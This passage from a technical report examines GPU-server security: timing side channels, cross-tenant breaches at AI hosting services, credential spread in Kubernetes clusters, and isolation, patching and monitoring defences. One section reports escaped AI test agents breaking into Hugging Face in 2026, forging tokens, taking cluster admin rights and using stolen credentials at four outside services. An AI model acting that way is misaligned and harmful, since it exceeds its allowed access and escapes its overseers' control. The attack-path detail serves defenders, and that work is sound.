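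AMX use can reveal what data a model learned from. Some models stop partway through their calculations once they are confident of an answer. They tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so they stop sooner on those and use AMX less. An attacker who can make the model process a particular record can then guess from the timing whether it was in the training set. If the model learned only from the records of cancer patients, for example, a correct guess would reveal that the person had been a cancer patient.

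Kalyanapu and colleagues correctly guessed whether a record was in the training set 81% of the time, on a small 24-layer language model that could stop after layer 12. They identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the other records. Those false alarms matter if the attacker has many records to test. If 100 out of 10,000 records were in the training set, the attack would flag 78 of them and about 1,584 others, so fewer than one in 20 flagged records would have been in the training set.

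The paper's higher success rates, 99% and 100%, are for detecting which path a model took through its layers, which is an easier task. The membership attack doesn't apply to a model that always runs every layer. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that blocks the most serious variants on its servers.

### Leaks between partitions and linked GPUs

Side channels on data-centre GPUs can cross boundaries meant to separate tenants. NVIDIA's hardware partitions (MIG) give each tenant a separate part of the chip's cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that one partition can't push another's data out of the cache. But they also found that when one partition issues a memory barrier, a certain type of read slows down in the others. A memory barrier is a command that makes the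 chip finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones.

The driver triggers these barriers whenever a program starts a new calculation on the GPU, and a language model does this constantly, in a pattern that depends on the model. By timing their own reads, Gu and colleagues could identify the model in the neighboring partition and estimate how many tokens (words or parts of words) the question and the answer contained, but they couldn't read the text of either.

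*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an earlier leak between partitions, through a store of recent address translations that all the partitions shared. *Veiled Pathways* reports another leak, which depends on the chip changing its speed with its workload.

The newest attack, from October 2026, affects NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. A single driver moves data between CPU and GPU memory for all tenants, so one tenant's data has to wait when another keeps the driver busy. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with 94% accuracy. They also estimated the number of tokens in a request with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but only for one small model handling one request at a time. Busy servers often handle many requests together, which would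 make such estimates harder.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The first reason is fair for a company that doesn't mind outsiders knowing which model it runs. The second doesn't apply, because the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection.

NVLink can leak too, even between tenants with separate GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied servers with eight GPUs. Traffic from one program slows another's on the same link, and NVIDIA's performance counters can show the total traffic of all users. On one server, the researchers used these signals to identify which of 18 applications was running. On Google Cloud, they could tell from one virtual machine which of a set of 3D characters another was drawing, with a score above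 88%. For this they had to install an older driver in their own virtual machine, because newer ones can restrict access to the counters. They tested only the P100 and V100, which are several generations old.

Other ways of sharing a GPU also leak information. In time-slicing, in which users take turns on the chip, an attacker can run an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn. The loop waits during the victim's turn, so its total running time reveals the length of that turn. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues used these timings to identify which model someone was training. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked NVIDIA's virtual GPUs and identified web pages that people were viewing on virtual desktops.

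### Recovering what users write

Most of these side channels reveal which program is running or how much work it is doing, but an attack from September 2026 recovered some of the content of conversations.

*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) targets sparse attention, which speeds up models that handle long texts. For each new token, the model reads only the most relevant parts of the earlier text, and which parts those are depends on the meaning. The researchers ran a spy program alongside the model on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU, and used cache timing to work out which areas of memory the model was reading. They had trained a classifier to link these patterns to known questions and answers.

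The classifier identified facts about the question, such as which of 60 illnesses it mentioned, with an average success rate of about 91%, and recovered about 87% of the tokens in the answers. The spy program slowed the victim by less than 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

These results depend on favourable conditions. Every request began with the same public instructions, and the attacker had prepared by using the same model and settings or by sending many questions to the victim's service. The classifier also chose each token from a fixed list drawn from its training examples, so it would probably miss an unusual name or a password. The researchers generated the medical questions from templates, but real users' questions would be more varied. The attack is still serious because it reads private answers without exploiting a software bug.

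| Attack | What the attacker shares with the victim | What leaked | Score | Under noise or other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATEBLEED | A CPU core with AMX | Whether a record was in the training set | 81% | Works only on models that can stop early |
| PAGE404 | A GH200, in separate partitions | Which of 20 language models was running | 94% | 72% on a different cloud provider's machine |
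| NVBleed | NVLink between separate GPUs | Which of 18 applications was running | Up to 97.8% | Not tested on newer GPUs |
| TIMESLICE-SANDWICH | A time-sliced GPU | Which of 20 models was in training | 94% | 74% on average with other programs running, 50% at worst |
| SparLeak | An unpartitioned GPU | Facts about questions, tokens of answers | 91% and 87% | Kept over 90% of its effectiveness |

Some of these scores are simple accuracy and others also account for false alarms, so they are only roughly comparable.

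### Compared with taking over the host

These leaks add little to the risk that a host takeover already poses to a company's large data stores. An intruder with root can copy databases, model files and access keys as fast as the network allows. None of the side-channel attacks described here copied a model's weights or a stored file, but the Rowhammer attacks that took over a GPU's page tables stole weights and keys.

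The channels are also slow. Researchers often measure them by having one program deliberately send data to another, which is much easier than spying on a victim who isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second between partitions in this way. At that rate, copying the 240 GB archive accessible from one hijacked server in the second ShadowRay campaign would take more than seven years. The NVLink channel was about eight times as fast, but copying the archive through it would still take most of a year.

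The risk is greater for data that is valuable in small amounts. The leak of a single answer from an AI model could seriously harm a hospital or law firm, and an attacker who stayed on the same chip for weeks could collect many. If the model searches company documents, its answers may contain passages from them. Knowing which model a company runs can also help an attacker choose inputs known to fool it.

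Side channels would also be hard to detect, because the attacker's program mostly times its own work and may never touch a file or account it isn't allowed to use.

### Remedies and their costs

Clearing memory is the obvious fix for leftover data. Wiping a whole card between customers should take well under a second, which is negligible when people rent the machine by the hour. Clearing local memory after every calculation would cause more delay because programs can start thousands of calculations a second, so it makes sense to clear it only when the chip switches between users. If the vendor hasn't provided a fix, developers can make their own programs clear local memory before exiting. Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that the compiler may remove the clearing instructions because nothing later uses the cleared values, and that it is difficult to check whether this has happened.

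Clearing memory doesn't stop timing leaks. The most reliable defence against side channels inside a GPU is to give each tenant a whole chip, but the tenant pays for capacity that may sit idle. This doesn't stop leaks over NVLink, so the provider also has to keep different customers off the same links. The equivalent defence against GATEBLEED is to keep different customers off the same CPU core.

Limiting precise timers makes measurements harder for attackers, but also for developers who need to find out why a program is slow. It may not be enough, since Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that hiding GATEBLEED would require a timer about 20,000 times coarser than the CPU's own. Restricting performance counters is less disruptive because few customers need to see traffic on shared links. The restriction has to apply outside the customer's virtual machine, or the customer can remove it by installing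 an old driver, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Designers can also remove the variation that reveals the victim's activity, though this slows programs or uses more power. Keeping AMX always on hides GATEBLEED's signal but uses up to 12% more power. Resetting it whenever the core switches between programs slows them by less than 2% if there are fewer than ten switches a second, but by about 30% at a thousand a second. For sparse attention, Chen and colleagues tried replacing 30% of the model's chosen tokens with random ones. On one model this reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 73%, but it also lowered the answers' quality score from 0.48 to 0.16, a loss few operators would accept.

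## From one GPU server to the wider network

Attacks on drivers, container software, GPU memory and management controllers can all give an attacker root on one server. Root on one machine gives no automatic rights on any other, so whether the break-in can expose the whole company depends on what the owner keeps on the server and which other systems accept requests from it.

### What an intruder finds on the server

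Root can read every file on the server and the memory of every running program. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because a running server has to decrypt its own files to use them. On a GPU server that does a company's AI work, the intruder will usually find several of these:

- keys to cloud accounts, which programs use to fetch data and save results
- credentials for the cluster software that gives the server its work
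- training data and company documents, often on a shared file system that looks like an ordinary folder
- model files, including private models
- passwords for databases and access keys for commercial AI models
- other tenants' programs, with their data and keys
- network connections to storage, and sometimes a route to the management network through the server's own BMC

The ShadowRay attackers reached many of these on real machines. AI gateways can hold an especially wide range of keys because they connect applications to models from many providers. TrendAI found that some companies also run AI agent tools on these gateways, under the gateway's own cloud identity, Voice&Data reports. One flaw in the gateway could then expose accounts in several clouds.

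Attackers can sometimes use a key without copying it. In an article for The Hacker News, the security company Intruder describes more than 90 tools for building AI agents, all open to anyone on the internet. One of the tools hid its stored keys from visitors, but an attacker could still have taken data through the services those keys gave access to.

### How one machine's identity can open others

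Many GPU clusters run Kubernetes, which assigns containers to servers. Each server has its own credential that proves its identity to the cluster's control software. The server uses this credential to collect its assigned containers and the passwords and keys they need, which Kubernetes calls secrets.

In a well-configured cluster, an intruder with root on one server can read only the secrets of the containers running there. But programs inside containers can have their own credentials, and administrators decide what each one allows. Suppose a monitoring tool runs on every server, and an administrator lets it read every secret in the cluster because that is easier than listing the few it needs. An intruder with root on any server can then use the tool's credential to read them all. If the credential also allows starting containers anywhere, the intruder can use it to take over the other servers.

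Cloud providers give a rented machine another identity, its cloud account. Programs on the machine can get temporary keys to this account from a metadata service that only that machine can reach, so administrators don't have to store permanent keys on the disk. Unless administrators restrict the service, however, a customer's container may be able to get the same keys, and with them all the machine's rights in the cloud.

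### Networks and file systems built for speed

The servers in a large training job exchange results constantly, so a company can't block most traffic between them as it can between office laptops, which rarely need to connect to one another. Because one slow connection can hold up all the others, many clusters use network cards that copy data directly between servers' memory without going through either server's kernel. This also bypasses the kernel's firewall and much of the host's security software.

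Shared file systems have a similar weakness. If any job may run on any server, every server needs access to the data for every job. Many of these systems also rely on each server to report which user is asking for a file, so an intruder with root on a server can claim to be any user. Stronger checks exist, but they take more work to run and can slow access.

Software for internal networks may not require a password. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Puts 60,000 Redis Servers at Risk of Exploitation* explains that the official container for Redis, a popular fast data store, requires no login by default because its developers expect owners to keep it off the internet. On an AI service, customers' code runs inside the internal network, so keeping Redis off the internet is not enough to protect it.

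Operators can limit access within a GPU cluster by dividing its fast network into partitions, and large cloud providers put customers on separate virtual networks. The evidence of weak barriers comes mainly from studies of individual services, rather than from a comparison of many clusters with many office networks.

### Wiz's studies of three AI services

In 2024 Wiz published studies of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, all of which run models for customers. Wiz's researchers started as ordinary customers and ran their own code, which the services allowed by design.

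Wiz researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face in the pickle format, which ran their commands when the service loaded it. The commands ran in a container on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. The container could reach the metadata service, so the researchers obtained the machine's cloud identity and exchanged it for the machine's Kubernetes identity. They could then list the containers in the cluster and read secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. Wiz describes no step that required root on the host.

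The researchers found another route through Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications. A finished application ran in a well-isolated container, but code that ran while the service was building the container could read or replace any container image in a store shared by many customers. An attacker could have used this to put malicious code into other customers' applications.

Wiz advised blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login for the image store. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack and more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems.

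Replicate's containers were harder to escape. In Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers had root inside their container but couldn't easily reach the host, and the container had no Kubernetes identity to steal. But it shared a network connection with another container that Replicate trusted to pass requests to the model. That second container had an open, unencrypted connection to a Redis queue holding requests from many customers.

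The queue required a password the researchers didn't have, so they inserted commands into the connection that was already open. With those commands, they redirected a request from another account they owned, read the prompt and changed the model's answer. An attacker could have done the same to requests from Replicate's other customers.

Replicate's staff gave their own explanation in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024). They knew the internal traffic needed encryption, but thought container isolation gave them time to add it. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the network privileges that made the attack possible. It had encrypted all internal traffic from the model containers by 20 February, and found no evidence that anyone else had used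 the flaw.

Wiz's *SAPwned* study of SAP AI Core went furthest. The researchers submitted a normal training job, which the service put in a container with very little network access. SAP's checks stopped the job from running as root, but not from running under the user ID of the program that filtered its traffic. The filter exempted traffic from that user ID, so the job could reach the internal network.

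The services there had few defences of their own:

- A logging service gave out the cloud keys for its archive to anyone who asked for its settings.
- Six shared file stores required no login and held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number.
- An installation service, also without a login, revealed keys to SAP's internal stores of software and container images. An attacker could have used them to alter the software that SAP AI Core ran.
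- The same installation service let the researchers start a container with full control of the cluster.

With administrator access to the cluster, the researchers could read the keys that customers had given SAP so that their AI jobs could fetch data. They tested this on their own account and recovered working keys to Amazon's cloud, an SAP database and a store of container images. An attacker who broke into SAP this way could therefore have used customers' keys to get into their systems, as far as those keys allowed.

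Wiz reported the flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP released a first fix on 16 February, but Wiz got around it with two new flaws, and SAP had fixed them all by 15 May. Wiz argues that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a takeover of the whole service to a minor incident. That seems right, because nearly every step after the first relied on a service that accepted requests from inside the network without a login.

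All the weaknesses in these three studies were in software or in how the companies had set it up, and none involved a flaw in a GPU, its memory or its driver. The researchers showed their access mostly on their own accounts, so their work shows what an attacker could have taken. No customer lost data to them.

An outside attacker may not need an account. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, a study of Google's Vertex AI service, describes an attack in which someone puts a poisoned model in a public collection and a company's staff later deploy it. Once running, the model could copy the company's private models.

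### From NVIDIA's container software to a whole cluster

A later Wiz project exploited software that exists only to support GPUs. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) used CVE-2024-0132, the first of the serious flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, to escape containers at two providers.

Replicate was one of them. The researchers uploaded a malicious container, reached the host's files and found the password to the same kind of shared request queue as before. Encrypting the traffic was no defence this time, because they could log in to the queue directly. An attacker could have read or interfered with other customers' prompts and answers.

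At DigitalOcean, the host's files included Kubernetes credentials with broad rights. The researchers used the credentials to list more than 700 machines and to read a stored key that apparently belonged to their own test container. They report that the credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. Both providers worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

The DigitalOcean case is the closest demonstrated path from GPU software to control beyond one server. It combined a software flaw with credentials that gave the server more access than it needed. If the server had been able to read only its own containers' secrets, the same escape would have exposed only the customers on that machine.

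### One chatbot, set up in two ways

A hypothetical company shows how much depends on the setup. It has 20 GPU servers in one Kubernetes cluster, and one of them runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions from 500,000 internal documents. For each question, a search finds the five most relevant passages and the model uses them to write an answer. Employees ask 2,000 questions a day. An attacker gains root access to the chatbot's server and keeps it for two and a half days.

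In the first setup, the search runs on the GPU server under an account that can read every document. The chatbot application is supposed to leave out documents an employee isn't allowed to see, but root lets the attacker bypass the application and copy all of them. A monitoring tool on the server can read all 40 secrets in the cluster, so the attacker can too. One is the password to a database of 300,000 customer records. The chatbot never uses that database, but its server can connect to it because the company's network is flat, meaning it has no internal barriers. Another secret lets the attacker start containers with root on the other 19 servers. All 20 servers also share a file system that holds the company's 12 private models.

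In the second setup, a separate server without a GPU checks who the employee is and searches only the documents that person may read. It sends the question and the five passages to the GPU server, which returns an answer. The GPU server holds one model and one key, and the key can only download that model. Its Kubernetes identity can't read any other secret. The network allows it to communicate only with the search server, the model store and the cluster's control software.

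| What the attacker gets | Broad credentials, flat network | Narrow credentials, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers under control | 20 | 1 |
| Company documents | 500,000 | Passages from at most 25,000 |
| Customer records | 300,000 | None, unless a passage quotes one |
| Stored keys and passwords | 40 | 1 |
| Private models | 12 | 1 |
| Questions asked during the break-in | 5,000 | 5,000 |

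The 25,000 is an upper limit, because popular documents would come up repeatedly. Even at that limit, the attacker would see only short passages from 5% of the documents.

The second setup does not protect the questions, because the model has to read them. After 30 days, the attacker would have seen 60,000 questions. The attacker could also change the answers in either setup. That could be enough to continue the attack if employees follow a false instruction from the chatbot, or if an application automatically runs commands that the model writes.

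Narrowing the credentials and dividing the network would work better together than either would alone. If only the credentials were narrowed, the attacker could still look for internal services that require no login, as Wiz did at SAP. Dividing the network but leaving the credentials broad would still let the attacker collect all 40 secrets, since every server has to reach the cluster's control software. The attacker couldn't reach the customer database, but any keys to cloud services might work from the attacker's own computer.

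The numbers are invented, but the first setup is plausible. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* covers a 2026 report in which the cloud security company Orca lists broad access rights among the common problems in companies' AI systems. Nearly 30% of the companies using AI kept at least one AI access key in an insecure place. Companies whose models search internal documents averaged 3.78 databases for this, each of which needs its own access rules. Orca sells products that look for these problems, and its figures don't show how many companies have all of them at once.

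### The break-in at Hugging Face

There appears to be no public case in which an attacker started with a hardware flaw in an accelerator and went on to steal data from across a company. The closest incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents, but it began with software flaws.

According to Elastic Security Labs, the agents' malicious dataset first made a processing program reveal files from its own container, including secrets, and then exploited a second flaw to run code there. The agents then took control of the machine and collected cloud and cluster credentials before spreading to other clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tailscale has confirmed that the agents also had a stolen key for a private network that used its software.

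The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the agents impersonated machines in the cluster, forged identity tokens and became Kubernetes administrators. They also gained permission to change some of the company's internal source code. This took about two and a half days and some 17,600 recorded actions. They also used exposed credentials during the attack to enter four accounts at other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

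Despite having administrator rights, the agents read customer content in only five datasets, which held solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages. The loss may have been small more because of the agents' goal than because of the company's defences. A criminal with the same access would have had reason to take much more.

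Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced credentials, rebuilt core systems and isolated its clusters. It also restricted access to the cloud metadata service, which Wiz had used against its model-hosting system two years earlier. The 2026 attack came through a different part of the platform, so the earlier fix may not have covered it.

The incident is good evidence that one compromised machine in an AI service can give an attacker access to much of the company's infrastructure. It is weaker evidence about accelerators, because the machine was processing datasets and may not have had a GPU.

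### What a hardware flaw would add

Researchers have demonstrated the two halves of the path separately. The Rowhammer teams gained root on a host and stopped there, while Wiz got onto a host through a software flaw and went on to reach the cluster. Nothing technical prevents an attacker from combining the two halves, because root gives access to the same files and credentials however the attacker gained it.

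An attacker might have little reason to use Rowhammer, though, because anyone in a position to try it can already run programs on the GPU and may have an easier way to spread. Wiz's researchers gained access to other customers' data at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP without root on the host, and only later used a container escape to get further. A hardware flaw matters most where the owner has closed those easier routes but still leaves powerful credentials on the host. In the second chatbot setup, even a perfect hardware attack would give the intruder only one server, one model and the questions employees asked it during the intrusion.

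## Isolating, patching and monitoring GPU servers

Narrow credentials and separate networks limit what an intruder can do after taking over a GPU server. Owners can also make a takeover less likely, and protect tenants from one another, by controlling how the hardware is shared, installing updates and watching for attacks. These measures cost money, slow the servers or take staff time. A research group whose members share all their data needs much less protection than a company that rents GPUs to strangers.

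### Sharing modes as security boundaries

Time-slicing does little to separate tenants. According to NVIDIA, the GPU gives every process an equal share of time, and a tenant can start any number of processes. If one tenant runs nine processes and the only other tenant runs one, the first gets 90% of the GPU's time. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends the method for programs that make little use of the GPU, such as services that are idle between requests.

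NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs share a GPU, also lets errors spread between them. In an example from NVIDIA, program A uses one GPU, program C uses another, and program B uses both. A fatal error in A also stops C, although A and C never use the same GPU. MPS normally accepts programs from only one user at a time. It has a mode for several users, but NVIDIA tells administrators to confirm first that they don't need isolation between those users. MPS is therefore better suited to one team's programs than to those of tenants who distrust each other.

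Hardware partitions (MIG) provide much stronger isolation, and NVIDIA says a heavy load in one doesn't slow memory access in another. But *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that partitions still share the connection to the host. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that partitions on the GH200 also share a pool of counters that track which host memory the GPU uses most. The kernel driver that containers share is a bigger weakness, because a flaw in it can let an attacker bypass the partitions.

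Virtual GPUs remove that weakness but rely on the virtual GPU manager on the host. Operators can also give each virtual machine its own hardware partition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that neither is possible on the GH200, because NVIDIA doesn't support virtual GPUs on Arm-based systems. They consider partitions in containers the strongest isolation available to tenants who share that chip.

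When a virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, the IOMMU confines the GPU to that machine's memory. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* warns that this doesn't automatically isolate the fast links between GPUs. On servers where a switch connects all the GPUs, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software sets up the routes and isolates groups of GPUs from each other, according to the cloud company Ubicloud.

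| Sharing mode | What tenants still share | Attacks that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing, in containers | The chip in turns, its memory, the driver, the host | Driver flaws, container escapes, Rowhammer, timing leaks, crowding out other tenants | Little idle capacity, but some time lost to switching |
| Concurrent processes (MPS), in containers | The chip at the same moment, its memory, the driver, the host | The same, plus errors that stop other tenants' programs | Very little idle capacity |
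| Hardware partitions (MIG), in containers | The driver, the host, a few parts of the chip | Driver flaws, container escapes, some timing leaks | Busy tenants can't borrow idle partitions |
| Virtual GPUs | The card, the virtual GPU manager, the hypervisor | Flaws in the manager or hypervisor, timing leaks | Fixed shares of memory, and more software to license and update |
| One card per virtual machine | The hypervisor, BMC and network cards, sometimes the links between GPUs | Hypervisor and firmware flaws, leaks over the links, data left on the card | Idle cards, and harder maintenance |
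| One server per tenant | Networks, storage, management systems | Network attacks, firmware altered by an earlier tenant | A whole server, often with eight GPUs, may sit idle |

It is unknown whether hardware partitions or virtual GPUs would contain a Rowhammer attack. Lin and colleagues left both out of their work on GPUBreach because operators mostly use them on cards with HBM, where nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack.

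### The economic case for sharing

A company can easily pay for isolation it doesn't need. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* explains that a small model, such as one that transcribes speech, may need only 10 GB of memory. If it has a card to itself, it often uses 10% or less of the card's computing power. An 80 GB A100 can hold seven partitions of about 10 GB each. At $3 an hour, the lower of the two A100 prices that Lumelsky and Elbaz gave, running seven such models on separate cards costs about $184,000 a year, compared with about $26,000 on one shared card.

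NVIDIA tested GPU sharing on a voice assistant made up of a language model and two speech models. At first each model had its own A100. NVIDIA then put both speech models on one card, reducing the total from three cards to two. These handled about 1.00 request per second per card with hardware partitions, but only 0.76 with time-slicing. NVIDIA reports that time-slicing reduced total throughput by 32%, so throughput per card was almost the same as with three cards. The same figures imply that partitions kept about 90% of the original throughput. Partitions therefore provided both stronger isolation and more throughput per card than time-slicing, though NVIDIA tested a single application whose language model always had its own card.

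Partitions waste some capacity too. NVIDIA gave each speech model half the shared card's memory but only three-sevenths of its cores, so a seventh of the cores went unused. As operators create and delete partitions, the free space can become split into pieces that don't fit the next tenant's workload.

Separate GPUs protect very little if the tenants are teams that are already allowed to see each other's data. They are also a poor first purchase for a company with more basic weaknesses. Criminals have mostly entered AI servers through exposed services and flaws in AI software, and spending an extra $158,000 a year on GPUs would fix neither. Separate GPUs are easier to justify when the tenants are strangers and the data includes medical records or a valuable private model, because one leak could easily cost more than the GPUs.

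### Stronger sandboxes for containers

gVisor, the extra layer between containers and the host's kernel, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the aim as extra protection against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs.

GPU requests are an exception. *GPU Support* explains that gVisor forwards them to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so an attacker can still try to exploit flaws in that driver. gVisor probably stops some attacks by refusing requests it doesn't support. But *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, says that gVisor does not aim to separate GPU users more strongly than the driver and hardware do.

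Google's managed Kubernetes service offers this kind of protection as an option, described in Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*. It costs nothing extra for GPU programs, but Google Cloud supports only CUDA programs and certain GPUs and driver versions. Some features may not work, including copying data directly between servers' memory. Large training jobs often need that feature, so the sandbox is better suited to running trained models.

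A lightweight virtual machine can protect the host from driver flaws as well. Each container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the host passes a whole GPU through to that virtual machine. The host is protected because NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine. If the Container Toolkit also runs inside, an escape through the toolkit reaches only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the card's firmware or the settings that confine the card. The main drawback is that each virtual machine needs its own card.

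### NIST's guidance

The main official guidance for large computing clusters is the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 4 May 2026 as Special Publication 800-234. It covers systems for scientific simulation, data analysis and AI training. The overlay adapts 60 security measures from NIST's standard list for moderate-risk systems to clusters where speed is essential.

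The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), divides a cluster into four zones:

- Users log in through the access zone.
- Their jobs run in the computing zone, on servers that the scheduling software assigns to them.
- Only administrators can enter the management zone.
- The storage zone provides files to the others, but only administrators can log in to its servers.

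Access rights in one zone don't have to carry over to another. Keeping them separate is sound practice for GPU clusters, because someone who breaks out of a job can then reach fewer systems.

The draft has only one measure specific to accelerators, which is to clear a user's data from a GPU before the next user gets it. This would prevent leaks like LeftoverLocals between successive users, but not timing leaks. The draft has no advice on choosing a sharing mode, and Guo and colleagues note that a cluster with several tenants may need its own version of the guidance. The draft therefore suits a university or company cluster better than a public GPU cloud.

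### Which updates interrupt work

Updates to a GPU server differ in what they interrupt and who has to install them:

| Layer | What usually has to stop | Who updates it when a customer rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries in the container image | The application | The customer |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Nothing already running, in most cases | The customer |
| GPU kernel driver | Every program using the server's GPUs | The customer |
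| Host kernel, hypervisor and virtual GPU manager | The whole server | The provider |
| BMC, DPU and other firmware | Often the whole server | The provider |

The toolkit runs mainly when a container starts, so administrators can usually update it without stopping a training run. Its flaws have let malicious images take over hosts, so it makes sense to install its patches first.

Driver updates are harder to schedule. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that some jobs run for longer than an organisation's deadline for installing patches, and that administrators may also have to wait for other suppliers to update software that depends on the patch. Many developers pin versions, fixing the exact driver and libraries an application uses so that its results and speed don't change unexpectedly. A new driver then needs testing before it is installed, and few organisations can afford a test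 cluster as large as the real one. Operators who run gVisor may also have to wait until it supports the new driver version.

Most of the delays on record, such as SUSE's 17 months for the 2024 toolkit flaws, are suppliers' delays. These delays don't show how long GPU operators take to install a driver once they know they need it.

### Updating a cluster in stages

Administrators can avoid shutting down a whole cluster by draining a few servers at a time. They tell the scheduler to send no new jobs to a server, wait for its current jobs to finish, install the updates, run a test and put it back into service. If the first few servers develop problems, administrators can stop before updating the rest.

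The time needed to update a cluster depends mainly on how long jobs can run. Suppose a cluster has 100 servers, jobs last up to a week, and each update takes an hour. If administrators drain five servers at a time and wait for every job to end, the 20 rounds could take 20 weeks. Guo and colleagues mention in the draft that administrators can run upgrades through the scheduler as maintenance jobs. If each server updates as soon as it is free, the whole cluster finishes in about a week. If jobs save their progress and can stop within an hour, updating the cluster five servers at a time takes only about 40 hours.

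A long job on one GPU can delay draining a server while its other seven GPUs sit idle. A training run that uses every server can't continue while some are out of service, so its owners have to save their progress and stop the run.

Cloud providers often update a server without interrupting customers by first moving their running virtual machines to another server. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules this out for virtual machines with a whole GPU passed through. The provider has to shut these machines down to update the host, so passing through a whole GPU can isolate tenants better but delay updates. When a flaw is critical, it is safer to stop accepting untrusted programs on affected servers until they are patched.

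### Networks and credentials

No monitoring tool, BMC or job-submission service on a GPU server needs to be open to the whole internet. Operators can restrict NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter to connections from their own monitoring system, a restriction that would have prevented the exposure Lava found. BMCs belong on a separate management network. Guo and colleagues recommend in the draft that administrators enter the management zone through an approved gateway and ordinary users connect by a different path.

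They also recommend a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when someone logs in to the cluster or switches to another identity inside it. Many clusters never check a logged-in user's identity again, because a check in the middle of a long job could stop it. An attacker who steals a session may therefore be able to use it for a long time.

Programs need narrow rights too. A training job might have a key that expires after an hour and can only read one dataset and write to one results folder. A stolen copy soon stops working, which helps if the thief has lost access to the server. An intruder who still has root on the server can renew the key the same way the job does, so administrators still need to limit what the key can do. Renewal also has to work reliably, or a two-week training run could fail after an hour.

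Encrypting data stores protects the data on lost disks and stolen backups. If each job gets a key to only the data it needs, encryption also limits what an intruder with root can read.

Encrypting traffic between servers is harder because it can slow the fast networks that training depends on. Guo and colleagues write in the draft that it may not be practical inside a cluster for now, and suggest private networks that outsiders can't reach instead. This works if the cluster runs only trusted code, but Wiz showed at SAP and Replicate that it isn't enough on a cloud service, so internal services there should still require logins.

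### Signals worth watching

Besides memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, OSG lists row remapping (the use of spare memory rows) among the signals that NVIDIA advises operators to monitor for Rowhammer. All three usually have ordinary causes, as do other warning signs on a GPU server:

| Signal | Possible attack | Common innocent cause | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in corrected memory errors | Rowhammer | A failing memory chip | See whether errors follow a user from card to card or stay with one card |
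| Uncorrectable errors or remapped rows | Rowhammer that has beaten ECC | A failing memory chip | Move the same job to a healthy card |
| Unexpected GPU reset | Rowhammer or a failed driver exploit | A program bug, driver fault or power problem | Check which programs ran before each reset |
| New container with full rights on the host | An intruder extending a container escape | GPU management or monitoring software | Compare it with a list of approved images and who started it |
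| Busy GPU with no scheduled job | Cryptocurrency mining | An administrator's test | Compare the GPU's own readings with the scheduler's records |
| BMC login or unexplained restart | An attack through the BMC | Maintenance | Compare it with the maintenance record |

False alarms can outnumber attacks. If one card in 200 develops a memory fault each month, an operator with 2,000 GPUs will get ten alarms a month without any attacker. OSG gives no threshold for an unusual number of errors, so operators must first learn what is normal for their own cards. The error counts also depend on ECC being on. An attacker who only times their own programs may trigger none of these alarms.

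Monitoring works worst in the GPU-sharing modes that separate tenants least. With time-slicing, NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter can't link its readings to particular containers. With MPS, the usual monitoring tools attribute all activity to the MPS server program, although its log identifies the process that caused a fatal memory fault. An operator might therefore see a problem on a shared GPU without knowing which tenant is causing it.

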